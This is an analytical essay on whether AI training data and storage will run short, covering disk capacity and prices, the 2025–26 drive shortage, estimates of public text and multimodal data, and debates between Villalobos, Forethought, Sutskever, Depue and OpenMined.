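Hayes's readers were not persuaded. One owned a dictionary of a million words and expected to look up perhaps 2,000 of them in a lifetime, but still wanted all of it. How much people can take in is therefore a poor guide to how much they want to keep. A professional photographer and film-maker produced 200 gigabytes in a day of video work. A former employee of a television network said that the network had filled about a terabyte a day and had to delete its oldest material to make room. These users are unusual, but Hayes is describing one person's files, and companies own most of the data that a developer might train on.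 He quotes a Google executive who said that YouTube needed more than a petabyte of new storage a day.

Hayes ends by doubting his own premise, because the information on his computer need not be for him. The computer might be analyzing data on his habits or collecting statistics from his refrigerator. Lesk already expected in 1997 that most storage would have to hold computer-generated data, because there would not be enough of anything else to fill it. His ceiling therefore applied only to what people produce. About ten years later, a columnist in the San Francisco Bay Guardian discussed Lesk's essay and agreed that all the world's phone calls and films could probably fit on existing computers, but proposed a law that information always expands faster than the means of storing it.

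In DBMS2's *Examples of machine-generated data* (2010), the database analyst Curt Monash argued that human-generated data can grow only as fast as human activity, while only budgets and the progress of chips limit machine-generated data. *Machine vs. human generated data*, a reply to Monash, narrows the category of machine-generated data. A website may log five records for every click, but the clicks come from people, so these logs also have a ceiling as long as the number of records per click stays about the same. Environmental sensors work without anybody present, so this limit does not apply to them.

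Trotman and Zhang left out this kind of data, as did Lin, who considered only data from human activity. The evidence for a ceiling on storage is therefore strongest for the kinds of data they considered. Because the first premise includes the word "usefully", the argument might still hold if most sensor readings are worthless. Lin warns against assuming this, since companies once regarded records of clicks as waste and later built businesses on them.

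The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Decadal Plan one pager* (2020) predicts that demand for memory will outgrow the world's supply of silicon, and it calls for research into reducing sensor data to the information that matters. The association, which represents the American chip industry, was asking for hundreds of millions of dollars a year to solve these problems, so it had a reason to make them look serious.

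Monash thought that keeping everything would never become affordable. In a comment on DBMS2's *Growth in machine-generated data* (2015), he reasoned that nobody could afford to store all machine data at the time, and that the progress that makes storage cheaper also makes machines produce more data. His conclusion follows only if storage capacity and machine data grow at similar rates. He estimated that machine data was growing at over 40 percent a year, with anecdotal evidence for 50 to 60 percent or more. Hayes's long-run rate for disk density is about 39 percent a year. If machine data grew at 40 percent, the share that fits on the same area of disk would hardly change, while at 60 percent it would halve about every five years. Neither Monash's estimate nor Hayes's is precise enough to show which case is right. The difference doesn't matter to a developer who trains only on text, but one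 who wants the raw output of every camera and sensor would have to keep choosing what to discard.

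## How much storage exists, what it costs and how much training needs

The usual figures for the world's data and storage come from International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm. StorageNewsletter's *64.2ZB of Data Created or Replicated in 2020* reports IDC's estimates for 2020. People and machines created or copied 64.2 zettabytes of data that year and kept less than 2 percent of it into 2021. The world's storage devices could hold 6.7 zettabytes in total. IDC expected data creation to grow by 23 percent a year until 2025 and storage capacity by 19.2 percent.

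Most of the data that nobody keeps never needed to be stored, so creating nearly ten bytes for every byte of capacity does not imply a severe shortage. IDC (2025) counts all data "created, captured, replicated, and consumed" in a year, which means that copies count as new data. Each person who streams a film adds its full size to the total. Data that a program holds for a moment and then overwrites also counts. Larini (2026), in *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, estimates that a tenth of the total is original content.

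Part of the gap does reflect a lack of affordable storage. IDC found that many organisations expected to get some value from their older data, but that the cost of storage held them back from keeping it longer.

For later years, Warbiany (2025), in *HDD Is The Backbone Of The Data Center*, a talk for the disk maker Western Digital, quotes IDC's 2024 forecasts:

| Year | Data created or copied (zettabytes) | Storage capacity (zettabytes) | Capacity as a share of the year's data |
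|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 64.2 | 6.7 | 10.4% |
| 2023 | 132.4 | 9.3 | 7.0% |
| 2028 (forecast) | 393.9 | 19.2 | 4.9% |

Between 2020 and 2023, data creation grew by about 27 percent a year, faster than IDC had forecast, while storage capacity grew by only about 11.5 percent a year. An earlier forecast, in StorageNewsletter's *Storage Capacity More Than Doubling WW by 2023 at 12ZB*, put 2023 capacity at 11.7 zettabytes, a quarter more than IDC later counted. IDC revises its methods between editions, so changes in counting may explain some of these differences.

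The newest estimates continue the pattern. Larini puts new data at 6.9 petabytes per second in 2025, or about 218 zettabytes for the year, and expects 17.1 petabytes per second by 2029. According to the IDC forecast in Toshiba's *Storage Trends 2026* (2026), storage capacity will reach nearly 20 zettabytes in 2029, almost double the 2025 level. That implies about 12 zettabytes for 2026, while the forecast Warbiany quotes implies about 14. If capacity had grown 19.2 percent a year from the 2020 figure, it would have reached 19 zettabytes in 2026. In the summary of IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025), a research manager attributes the slower growth partly to pressure on supply.

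IDC's capacity figure counts new devices minus those that fail or that owners retire. It includes empty space, as well as phones and home computers that no AI developer can use. It doesn't account for whether the stored data are duplicates, legal to train on, or useful for training. Other firms count different kinds of storage. Gartner, which Tom's Hardware cites, expects data centres alone to need 3.19 zettabytes by 2029.

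### The price of a terabyte

In 1967, keeping one typed page on the disk of a shared computer at MIT cost about 11 cents a month. If a page takes three kilobytes, a terabyte would have cost more than $30 million a month. By 2016 storage was over ten million times cheaper.

For about thirty years, the price of a byte on disk fell by 30 to 40 percent a year. At that pace, anyone who could afford to keep a file for a few years could afford to keep it forever. If the cost of storing a file falls by 35 percent a year, the total cost of keeping it forever is 1/0.35, or about 2.9 times the first year's cost. If the cost falls by only 15 percent a year, the total is about 6.7 times the first year's cost.

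The fall in disk prices began to slow around 2010, and by 2014 a byte on disk cost more than seven times what the old trend implied. Warbiany reports that Western Digital's price per terabyte fell by 81 percent between 2014 and 2024, after inflation, or about 15 percent a year. At 35 percent a year, the price would have fallen by almost 99 percent.

Prices fell more slowly because the density of data on disks grew more slowly. In a comment on *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), Matt Klusas cites a National Academies report in which disk density grew about 39 percent a year in the 2000s but 7.6 percent a year between 2009 and 2018. Western Digital's drives show a similar slowdown. Its 2014 model held 6 terabytes on five platters, and its 2024 model held 32 terabytes on eleven. Capacity per platter grew only 2.4 times, or about 9 percent a year. The rest of the increase came from adding platters, which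 lowers the price per byte less because each extra platter costs money to make.

A physical limit hinders further progress with the old method. Very small magnetic regions lose their data unless they are made of a material that holds its magnetisation firmly, and an ordinary write head is too weak to magnetise such a material. Heat-assisted recording solves this by briefly heating each spot with a laser while the head writes to it. An industry group expects the method to raise density by 20 percent a year past 2030, and Shilov (2026), in *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027*, reports that the drive maker Seagate will soon begin testing 50-terabyte drives. The industry's schedules for this technology deserve some doubt, because Seagate planned in 2016 to ship heat-assisted drives the following year, but in 2025 Warbiany still described the industry as on the verge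 of adopting them widely.

Prices can also jump when production fails. Floods in Thailand in 2011 hit disk factories and nearly halved the world's supply. Demand hardly changed, since few buyers lived in the flooded areas. Disk prices nearly doubled at once, then fell slowly as the factories recovered. Buyers paid roughly as much in total as before for about half the disks, so many must have postponed purchases or done without. The long slowdown had started the year before, so the floods did not cause it.

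### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Western Digital raised the price of all its disks. That month the research firm TrendForce reported that the wait for high-capacity data-centre drives had grown from a few weeks to more than a year. By early 2026 Western Digital and Seagate had sold all or nearly all of their production for the year (heise, *WD and Seagate confirm*). Western Digital also had agreements for later years with three of its five largest customers, including one agreement that ran through 2028. By July Seagate had committed most of its data-centre capacity into 2028. *AI infrastructure fuels rising cloud storage demand across data centres* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes customers trying to secure disks for 2029.

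Smaller buyers had to compete for what was left. By early 2026, disk prices in German shops were 20 to 50 percent above their mid-2025 level. In the United States, a 24-terabyte consumer drive that sold for about $245 in 2025 reached $499 in January 2026. Protasov (2026), in *Hard Drive Shortage 2026*, compared archived and current pages from one American reseller and found that a refurbished 24-terabyte drive had risen from $299 to $699 in a year and was out of stock. Protasov's company sells refurbished drives and gains if readers expect prices to stay high, but anyone can check the archived pages.

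Flash storage, which keeps data in memory chips and is faster than disk, became scarce too. IDC's *Enterprise Storage Systems Market Insights* (2026) covers the storage systems that manufacturers such as Dell sell to businesses. The price of these systems rose from about 29 to 39 cents per gigabyte between the first and second quarters of 2026, and IDC expects manufacturers to ship less capacity in 2026 than in 2025. These figures exclude equipment that the largest cloud companies order directly, so the world isn't necessarily adding less storage overall.

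Disk makers shipped about 504 exabytes (an exabyte is a thousandth of a zettabyte) in the second quarter of 2026, 5.6 percent more than in the first. Unlike in Thailand, where supply had collapsed, supply grew in 2026, but demand grew faster. Higher production costs can't be the whole explanation either, because Western Digital's gross margin rose from 38.4 to 46.1 percent of revenue in a year.

There is a good case that this shortage comes from slow factory expansion. Seagate has chosen not to build more drives and plans to grow only by fitting more data on each one. Flash makers held back on new factories after a glut during the pandemic, and the next ones will not open until about the end of 2027. Some of the demand may also be temporary, because businesses are buying early in the expectation that prices will rise further, according to *Worldwide External Enterprise Storage Systems Market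 Grows 33.6% in the Second Quarter* (Yezhkova and Seminara, 2026). Yezhkova and Seminara foresee no meaningful relief before 2028.

Whether prices then fall depends on how fast demand and supply grow, which nobody knows well. Protasov cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that demand for disks is growing by 40 to 50 percent a year and supply by 30 to 35 percent. If prices stayed the same and both grew at the midpoint of their range, demand would outgrow supply by about 9 percent a year, or 31 percent over three years. MarketBeat reports that Western Digital expects demand to grow more slowly, by more than 25 percent a year and perhaps by somewhere in the thirties. Supply growth of 30 to 35 percent would be about enough to meet that demand.

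The small number of hard disk makers is a reason to expect high prices for longer. Over 220 companies have made hard disks since 1956, but only Seagate, Toshiba and Western Digital remain, and all three have recently increased their profits. A Seagate executive called the price rises "the new normal", though Seagate benefits if its customers believe that. Competition could still lower prices, since Toshiba is seeking a larger share of the market, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Toshiba is chasing a bigger slice of the AI storage boom*.

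By autumn 2026, storage prices showed no sign of falling. In its October update, IDC expects them to stay high until at least late 2027, and expects new capacity in 2028 only to stop further increases. At the end of October, Bishop (2026) also reported sharply higher disk prices in *Why are hard drives so expensive right now?* and blamed AI. No physical limit prevents companies from building more factories, so the evidence suggests that the shortage will last several years but not be permanent. It does, however, contradict the idea that storage steadily becomes cheaper on its own.

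### What a training run has to store

The text a leading developer uses to train a model takes up little storage. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026). A token of English text is about four characters, or four bytes, so the whole collection takes up about 60 terabytes and fits on two of Western Digital's 32-terabyte drives.

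The shortage makes almost no difference to the cost of training on text. Protasov cites a price index from the storage company VDURA in which a disk of about 30 terabytes rose from $495 to $1,216 in a year, so two such disks went from $990 to about $2,430. Wilson and colleagues give the electricity for training Llama 3.1 as 21.5 gigawatt-hours. That would cost about $1.7 million at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 700 times as much as the disks. The rise in disk prices has probably not changed anyone's training on text, so disk space for text passes the practical test of abundance.

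Larger collections are still cheap to keep. DCLM-Pool, one of the largest public collections of text for training, contains over 240 trillion tokens. It needs nearly a petabyte, or about 32 disks of 30 terabytes, which would cost around $39,000 at the 2026 price. Backup copies would double or triple the cost. Disks are also fast enough for training on text. Reading 60 terabytes once over a sixty-day run requires only 12 megabytes per second, which a single disk can deliver.

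Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training so that they can resume after a failure, take more space. A checkpoint usually contains the parameters and the running averages used to calculate the next adjustments to them. This commonly takes 12 to 14 bytes per parameter, so one checkpoint of a model the size of Llama 3.1 would take about 5 terabytes. A thousand of them would take 5 petabytes, over 80 times as much as the text, though developers can delete old ones. These are estimates based on common practice, not Meta's own figures.

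For checkpoints, storage speed can matter more than capacity. Saving 5 terabytes in one minute requires storage that can write more than 80 gigabytes per second. This helps explain why developers buy flash despite its higher price. Warbiany put the price of flash per terabyte at more than six times that of disk in 2025, and VDURA's 2026 index puts it at more than 18 times.

Video needs far more space than text. At 2.5 gigabytes an hour, roughly the rate of a high-definition film, the 60 terabytes that hold Llama's text would fit only 24,000 hours of video. One camera recording continuously would fill that space in less than three years. Wilson and colleagues describe Ego4D, 3,670 hours of video that 923 people filmed from their own point of view specifically for AI. At the same rate, it would take about 9 terabytes. Ten million hours would need 25 petabytes, or about $1 million worth of disks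 at the 2026 price. That is a substantial expense, but a large company can afford it.

Text takes up too little space to explain why disks ran out. An executive at Western Digital divides AI's demand for storage into three parts, MarketBeat reports. Developers need space to train and retrain models. Companies that run models keep the answers and the intermediate reasoning steps for later use. Makers of robots and self-driving cars have begun to collect video on a large scale. MarketBeat gives no figures for these parts, so we cannot say how much of the shortage is due to training.

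Text records of conversations can't account for much of the storage space. If people had a billion exchanges a day with AI models and each was 2,000 tokens long, a full record would take 8 terabytes a day, or about 3 petabytes a year. This is fifty times as much as Llama's training text but only slightly more than a millionth of what disk makers ship. Images, video and intermediate data must take up much more.

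Many purchases also have little to do with training. The largest cloud companies buy an estimated 60 to 70 percent of the world's disk output and store data for customers of every kind. Toshiba lists surveillance among the growing uses. *Worldwide External Enterprise Storage Systems Market Accelerates to 22.7% Growth* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reports that many businesses put off replacing old storage in 2024 and 2025 while they spent on AI servers, and are replacing it now.

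### Recording everything, all the time

Storage would become a serious limit if developers wanted to train on everything that people see and hear. In the extreme case from *Stages of data gathering for AI training*, a billion people with wearable recorders produce 22 zettabytes a year. That is more than the world's entire storage capacity in 2026, which would be 19 zettabytes based on IDC's 2020 figure and growth rate, or 12 zettabytes based on its newer forecast.

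To keep the recordings permanently, the world would have to add 22 zettabytes of capacity every year. If capacity grows at a steady 19.2 percent a year from 6.7 zettabytes in 2020, net additions will be about 3 zettabytes in 2026, 18 in 2036 and 21 in 2037, reaching the required level around 2037. If it grows at 15.6 percent a year from 9.3 zettabytes in 2023, as Warbiany's figures imply, net additions will be about 1.9 zettabytes in 2026 and reach the required level around 2043. Disk makers currently ship about 2 zettabytes a year, some of which replaces old drives, so the slower projection looks more accurate.

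The number of people and the detail of the recordings are guesses, and the dates change considerably with them:

| What people record | Zettabytes a year | Additions reach this level at 19.2% growth | At 15.6% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion people, sound only, 0.35 GB a day | 0.13 | before 2026 | before 2026 |
| 100 million people, 60 GB a day | 2.2 | before 2026 | 2027 |
| 1 billion people, 60 GB a day | 22 | 2037 | 2043 |
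| 1 billion people, 240 GB a day | 88 | 2045 | 2052 |
| 8 billion people, 60 GB a day | 175 | 2049 | 2057 |

These dates assume that the recordings use all new storage capacity. If they used only a tenth of it, the 2037 date would move to about 2050. A backup copy of everything would add another four or five years. Faster growth would bring the dates forward. If capacity grew by 30 percent a year from 14 zettabytes in 2026, additions would reach 22 zettabytes around 2034.

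The price of disks would probably stop such a project before a shortage of them did. Each person would need about 22 terabytes of new storage a year. Morgan Stanley estimates that manufacturers charge about $15 per terabyte for data-centre disks and are aiming for $25 to $30. Storing one copy of a year's recordings would therefore cost $330 to $660 per person. For a billion people, that is at least $330 billion a year, about eleven times the disk industry's expected revenue for 2026.

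A developer could delete recordings after training on them. If it deleted everything after 30 days, a billion people's recordings would take up 1.8 zettabytes at any time, slightly less than disk makers ship in a year. It would need fewer disks, but it would also need many more chips to process the 60 exabytes of new recordings that arrived every day.

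## How much of what is recorded can improve a model

Cheap storage ensures that a recording exists, but the recording can improve a model only if the developer can obtain it and it contains something the model has not already learned from other data.

Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web, supplies much of the text in most training sets. It contains over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). But many of these are repeat captures of the same page. In 2024, its more than 250 billion pages came from only 75 billion distinct addresses, according to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, rewritten in 2024). Plain text makes up only 5 to 10% of a page's bytes, and much of the rest is code. Even after removing duplicates, developers get the best results by discarding most of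 the remaining text.

### The stock of public text

Villalobos and colleagues start by estimating the number of pages in Google's search index from how many results Google reports for individual words. For example, if a word appears on one web page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index has about 250 billion pages. They do this for 100 words, from common to rare. Their central estimate is 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

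An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes, so 250 billion pages hold about 440 trillion tokens. The published figure is higher, at 510 trillion, because it is the median of a simulation that varied all three numbers. Its 95 percent range is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, and most of that uncertainty comes from the number of pages.

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the amount of text online from the number of internet users. They calculated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and about 3,100 trillion across all years. The total includes posts that search engines cannot reach, so they treat it as an upper bound on the size of the indexed web.

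Villalobos and colleagues then adjust the raw stock for quality and repetition. Filtering experiments suggest that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text without much harm to the model. A model can still learn from a second or third pass over the same text, so they treat repetition as multiplying the data by up to five. For example, keeping a quarter of 510 trillion tokens and multiplying by 2.5 for repetition gives about 320 trillion. They estimate the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

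Only part of this is text that a developer could download now. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a lecture by a researcher at the chip maker Nvidia, estimates that about 15 trillion tokens of filtered Common Crawl text are available. That is 12 percent of the 130 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues attribute to the archive, which implies strict filtering. To get from 15 trillion to 300 trillion, a developer would have to collect about four times as much of the web as Common Crawl has, and then gain another factor of five by repeating the text in training.

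### When training would use it up

Villalobos and colleagues project demand for training data in two ways and give each equal weight. The first extends the trend across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, whose training sets grew 2.4-fold a year. The largest sets had around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and would reach 400 trillion in just over four years at that rate.

The second projection starts from forecasts of training compute. If compute is 6ND and the best number of tokens is 20 per parameter, then N = D/20, and the best amount of data for a given amount of compute is

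D = √(20C/6)

A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would therefore need about 410 trillion tokens. In the combined projection, the largest training run uses the whole effective stock in 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. If developers use five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, the date moves to 2027.

As with the ceiling on recording, a large error in the estimated size of the stock has little effect on the date it runs out. When demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock ten times larger lasts only 2.6 years longer.

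The predicted date has already moved once. In the 2022 version of *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues expected developers to use up high-quality text before 2026, most likely in 2024. They expected low-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060. They gave a 20 percent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training by 2040.

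That version put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, on the assumption that about half had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could do better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Other experiments showed that models could train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five. The web had not grown much in two years, but researchers had found that more of it was usable. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the whole stock in the earlier estimate.

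The 2024 estimate of the stock of text is still in use. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, covers computing and data centres but gives no newer figure. The forecast of demand is easier to check. It starts at 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and grows 2.4-fold a year, which implies 58 to 86 trillion in 2026. The scale on Tramel's February 2026 chart of training sets for openly released models ends at 40 trillion.

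If training sets resume their old growth rate from 40 trillion, they will still reach 400 trillion in late 2028. But they grew from 15 to 40 trillion in under two years, which is only about 1.7-fold a year, and at that pace they would reach 400 trillion in 2030. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep the size of their training sets secret, so the true figure could be higher.

### Slow growth in text, fast growth in computing

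Kim and colleagues compare web data, which grows about 3 percent a year, with the computation used for pretraining, which grows about fourfold a year. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's November dashboard shows training computation growing fivefold a year. Over five years, web data would grow by 16 percent, and computation would grow by a factor of about 1,000 at Kim and colleagues' rate or 3,000 at Epoch AI's.

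The shortage is smaller than this comparison suggests, because the best amount of data grows only with the square root of compute, so four times the compute calls for twice the text. If compute grew fourfold a year, the need for text would still grow 32-fold in five years.

The figure of 3 percent is uncertain, and Villalobos and colleagues allow for anything from 0 to 10 percent. Google's index has hardly grown in a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear, or because Google limits its size. But even growth of 10 percent a year would add only 61 percent in five years, so the uncertainty makes little difference.

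People also write a shrinking share of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, and that the share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year. The estimates come from running detection programs on 5.1 million pages and correcting for the programs' errors. If the total number of pages grew by 3 percent over the previous year, the number without any AI text fell by about 7 percent.

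Developers still have the older human text, and a page that AI has edited may still contain a person's knowledge. AI text is also less common where quality is likely to be higher. It appears on 11.6 percent of pages from the sites most central to the web's network of links, compared with 27.5 percent of pages from sites at the edges. The stock that Villalobos and colleagues estimated therefore still exists, but little new human text is being added to it.

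### Counting pictures, sound and video

If text runs short, developers could train more on other recordings. To compare these with text, researchers convert them into tokens. For a picture, a program called an encoder produces a sequence of codes from a fixed list, and these codes serve as the tokens. Epoch AI cites one model, Chameleon-34B, that uses 1,024 codes per image, and more efficient encoders that need as few as 32. Each of those 32 codes comes from a shorter list than a text token does and so carries less information, so the image is equivalent to about 22 text tokens.

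Epoch AI's central guess is that an image or a second of video is equivalent to 22 tokens. The internet has around 10 trillion of each, which comes to 440 trillion tokens, similar to the raw stock of text. If each image or second counted as 1,024 tokens, the same material would come to 20 quadrillion. The token count therefore depends partly on the encoder and doesn't measure how much a model would learn.

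Sound has the same problem. Encoders can compress it to 1,500 bits per second. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so a second of sound counts as about 90 tokens, and the 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds of public audio count as 50 to 100 trillion. But people speak at only 100 to 160 words a minute, and Villalobos and colleagues put the limit for speech at 4 or 5 tokens per second. If only the words matter, 90 tokens per second is about 20 times too high.

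Epoch AI combines text, images, video and audio into an estimate of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens by 2030. It explains the upper end with an example:

| Step | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web, high estimate | 2 quadrillion |
| 40 trillion images and seconds of video, at 100 tokens each | 4 quadrillion |
| Text and visual data together | 6 quadrillion |
| After the stock doubles by 2030 | 12 quadrillion |
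| After filtering removes 80 percent | 2.4 quadrillion |
| After ten passes over the data | 24 quadrillion, or roughly 20 |

The published range comes from a simulation that varies all these assumptions. Because the assumed values are multiplied together, moderate disagreements about each one lead to a fiftyfold range in the result. The example also counts ten passes over the data as ten times as much data, whereas Villalobos and colleagues allowed at most a factor of five for repetition. With their limit, the upper end would be 12 quadrillion.

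Video also takes far more storage per token than text. At 2.5 gigabytes an hour, one second of video takes up about 700,000 bytes. If that second is worth 22 tokens, or 88 bytes of text, video needs about 8,000 times as much storage as text for the same number of tokens. Even at 1,024 tokens per second, it needs about 170 times as much.

One reason is that consecutive frames are nearly identical. Much of what does change, such as the movement of leaves, is of little use for learning about anything else, while a writer has already picked out what seemed worth saying. The ratio also depends on what the model is for. A robot can learn from video how a full cup tips over, which is hard to learn from text. It is less clear whether such material improves a model's use of language. Epoch AI cites experiments in which training on speech and text together worked better than training on either alone,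 but it finds too little research to conclude that this holds generally.

Nobody knows how much a language model could learn from scientific measurements in astronomy and genomics, which are noisy and highly repetitive. The two fields produce several million terabytes of compressed data a year. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, ignoring noise and repetition, this would come to about 10^18 tokens, a thousand times their estimates for text, images and video.

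### Quantity, quality and coverage

A total number of tokens does not show whether the data contain what a model needs. Forethought, in its September 2026 paper on data bottlenecks, divides shortages into three types:

- **Quantity.** The developer needs more data of a kind it already has, such as more Wikipedia articles.
- **Quality.** The developer has data on a skill but needs better demonstrations of it, such as experts' step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems.
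- **Coverage.** The data do not show a skill at all. A collection of finished financial spreadsheets, for example, does not show how an analyst builds one.

Cheap storage helps most with the quantity of data. It helps with coverage only if somebody records the missing activity, and most people have never had a reason to record every step of their work. It does little for quality, because a million more hours of ordinary work might not include a single excellent solution to a hard problem.

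Forethought thinks that limits on the quantity and quality of data are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. It also finds it plausible that a lack of data will delay the point at which AI can do AI research as well as people can. Its main argument is about what happens after that, when AI systems improve their own software faster and faster while the number of chips grows slowly.

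Two problems would slow such systems down. Today's models learned current techniques from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote. When AI invents a new technique, no such material exists, so the AI has to produce it or get better at learning from a few examples. Developers have also used human experts to improve data, but once AI is better than those experts, it has to create better examples from scratch.

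Forethought expects these problems to slow every stage of progress by a similar proportion. Suppose successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the total time.

The argument depends on the delay staying roughly proportional. If the first improvement took 1.5 times as long, the second 3 times and the third 6 times, each would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought expects the proportion to stay constant because every new technique starts without a body of human writing about it, so the tenth is at no greater disadvantage than the first. That is plausible for written explanations but less certain for quality, since better examples may become harder to produce and check as the problems become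 more advanced.

### Learning from much less data

For the rest of the economy, Forethought makes a stronger assumption. It expects AI researchers, by then mostly AI systems, to find learning algorithms that need no more data than people do. A thousand people in each occupation could then record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would give an AI about 300 years of experience in that job. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year.

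The best evidence for the premise is that people already learn this way. Lesk estimated that a person takes in six gigabytes of words in seventy years, which is about 1.5 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 was trained on 10,000 times as many. The comparison is rough, because people also learn from what they see and do, and a language model learns far more facts than any one person knows. But it suggests that current methods are far from the limit.

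Forethought also argues that a good learning algorithm would work well beyond the tasks researchers developed it on. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same algorithm to master chess and Go. Engineers designed the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human brains can learn mathematics, although they evolved long before anyone did it.

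These examples show that a learning algorithm can transfer, but not that it will need little data. Chess and Go programs can play against themselves any number of times. Epoch AI reports that DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much computation on simulated games for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, as on training the network itself. An AI learning to run a factory has no such perfect simulator. The human brain is better evidence, but it shows only that efficient learning is possible, not when anyone will reproduce it.

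Progress is hard to measure. Kim and colleagues matched a standard method with about a fifth of the data, in experiments with only 200 million tokens. That gain is large, but much smaller than a factor of 10,000. According to research that Villalobos and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, but nobody knows how much of this comes from using less data. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will match human efficiency. It places more hope in models that learn from the material in front of them as they work, or in an entirely new method.

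The premise may well be true, but in 2026 it is still a forecast about research nobody has done. If it is false, the four months of recordings would be far too little.

### One internet or 180 zettabytes

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, made the best-known case that training data are scarce. He argued that computing power keeps growing but data do not, because "we have but one internet". The Computing article *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports that he compared data to a fossil fuel and predicted that pretraining in its existing form would end.

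Sutskever was accepting an award for a 2014 paper he wrote with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). Tramel recounts that eleven months later Vinyals, by then a leader of Google's Gemini project, announced a large improvement between two versions of Gemini and wrote that there were "No walls in sight".

The two statements are compatible. Sutskever was right that the web grows slowly compared with computing, but saying that developers had "run out" was an overstatement when known training sets were about a twentieth of the estimated effective stock. Vinyals's result shows that models kept improving, but not that web text was plentiful, because developers can also improve models with better methods or other data.

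In *A Stargate for Data* (2026), Will Depue accepts that free public data are running out and concludes that developers should spend far more on collecting other data. He calls the internet a one-time subsidy that people built up over decades for other purposes. He estimates that developers already pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data and expects total spending to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. Outside spending would have to almost double every year to reach that amount.

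Depue thinks the main limit is which tasks the data covers. He argues that current models would be as good at accounting, or at many medical and legal tasks, as they are at programming if they had equally good data. This is difficult to test, because programs are also unusually easy to check automatically, which may partly explain why models are good at writing them. But missing information is a good objection to relying on efficient learning, since even an algorithm that can learn an undocumented procedure from one example still needs that example. Forethought would reply that people could record it quickly. They therefore disagree mostly about how many recordings an AI needs and how soon someone can obtain them.

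Money is better spent on small amounts of information that the web doesn't contain than on increasing the total quantity of text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day could write about 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That would be less than a third of the effective stock of public text.

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* argues that data is short mainly because AI developers lack access to what exists. The non-profit estimates that AI has used less than 0.01 percent of all data and that more than 180 zettabytes remain, mostly in private hands. It builds systems for using private data without handing it over, so this argument supports its own work.

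The figure of 180 zettabytes is misleading. It is close to the total data created and copied in a single year, most of which nobody keeps. The data that is kept includes many duplicates, so the share of bytes that AI has used is a poor measure of how much is left to learn.

Counting text gives a more modest result. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook contain about a quadrillion tokens, and instant messages another quadrillion. Adding a high estimate for the public web brings the total to about 3 quadrillion, roughly six times their central estimate for public text. Using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. OpenMined makes a stronger case when it points to particular kinds of private data, such as health records, which contain information that no amount of public text could replace.

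### Permission, privacy and payment

Copyright would greatly limit training data if developers needed permission for everything. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) collects 8 terabytes of text that is in the public domain or has an open licence. That is about 2 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3.1. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, an earlier public collection called The Pile included pirated books and went offline after criticism.

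Epoch AI doubts that copyright will greatly reduce the total supply. The law was unsettled at the time of its analysis, individual authors often cannot prove that a developer used their work, and large publishers can sell licences. OpenAI has agreements with The Atlantic and Time, for example. But copyright may limit the quality of the supply more than its quantity, because the owners most able to enforce their rights, such as book publishers and newspapers, often have the best material.

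Pages that people can still read for free can also become unavailable to AI developers. OpenMined reports that AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, overload some sites and that AI answers keep readers away from the original pages. Many publishers have responded by blocking crawlers, which also hinders archives and academic research.

Privacy is a greater obstacle for messages and personal records. Villalobos and colleagues call training on them a grave violation of users' privacy and expect legal challenges. Ownership is also divided. Rival companies control the messages, and hospitals, insurers and patients each hold part of a person's medical history, so one developer is unlikely to get all of this data for a single training run.

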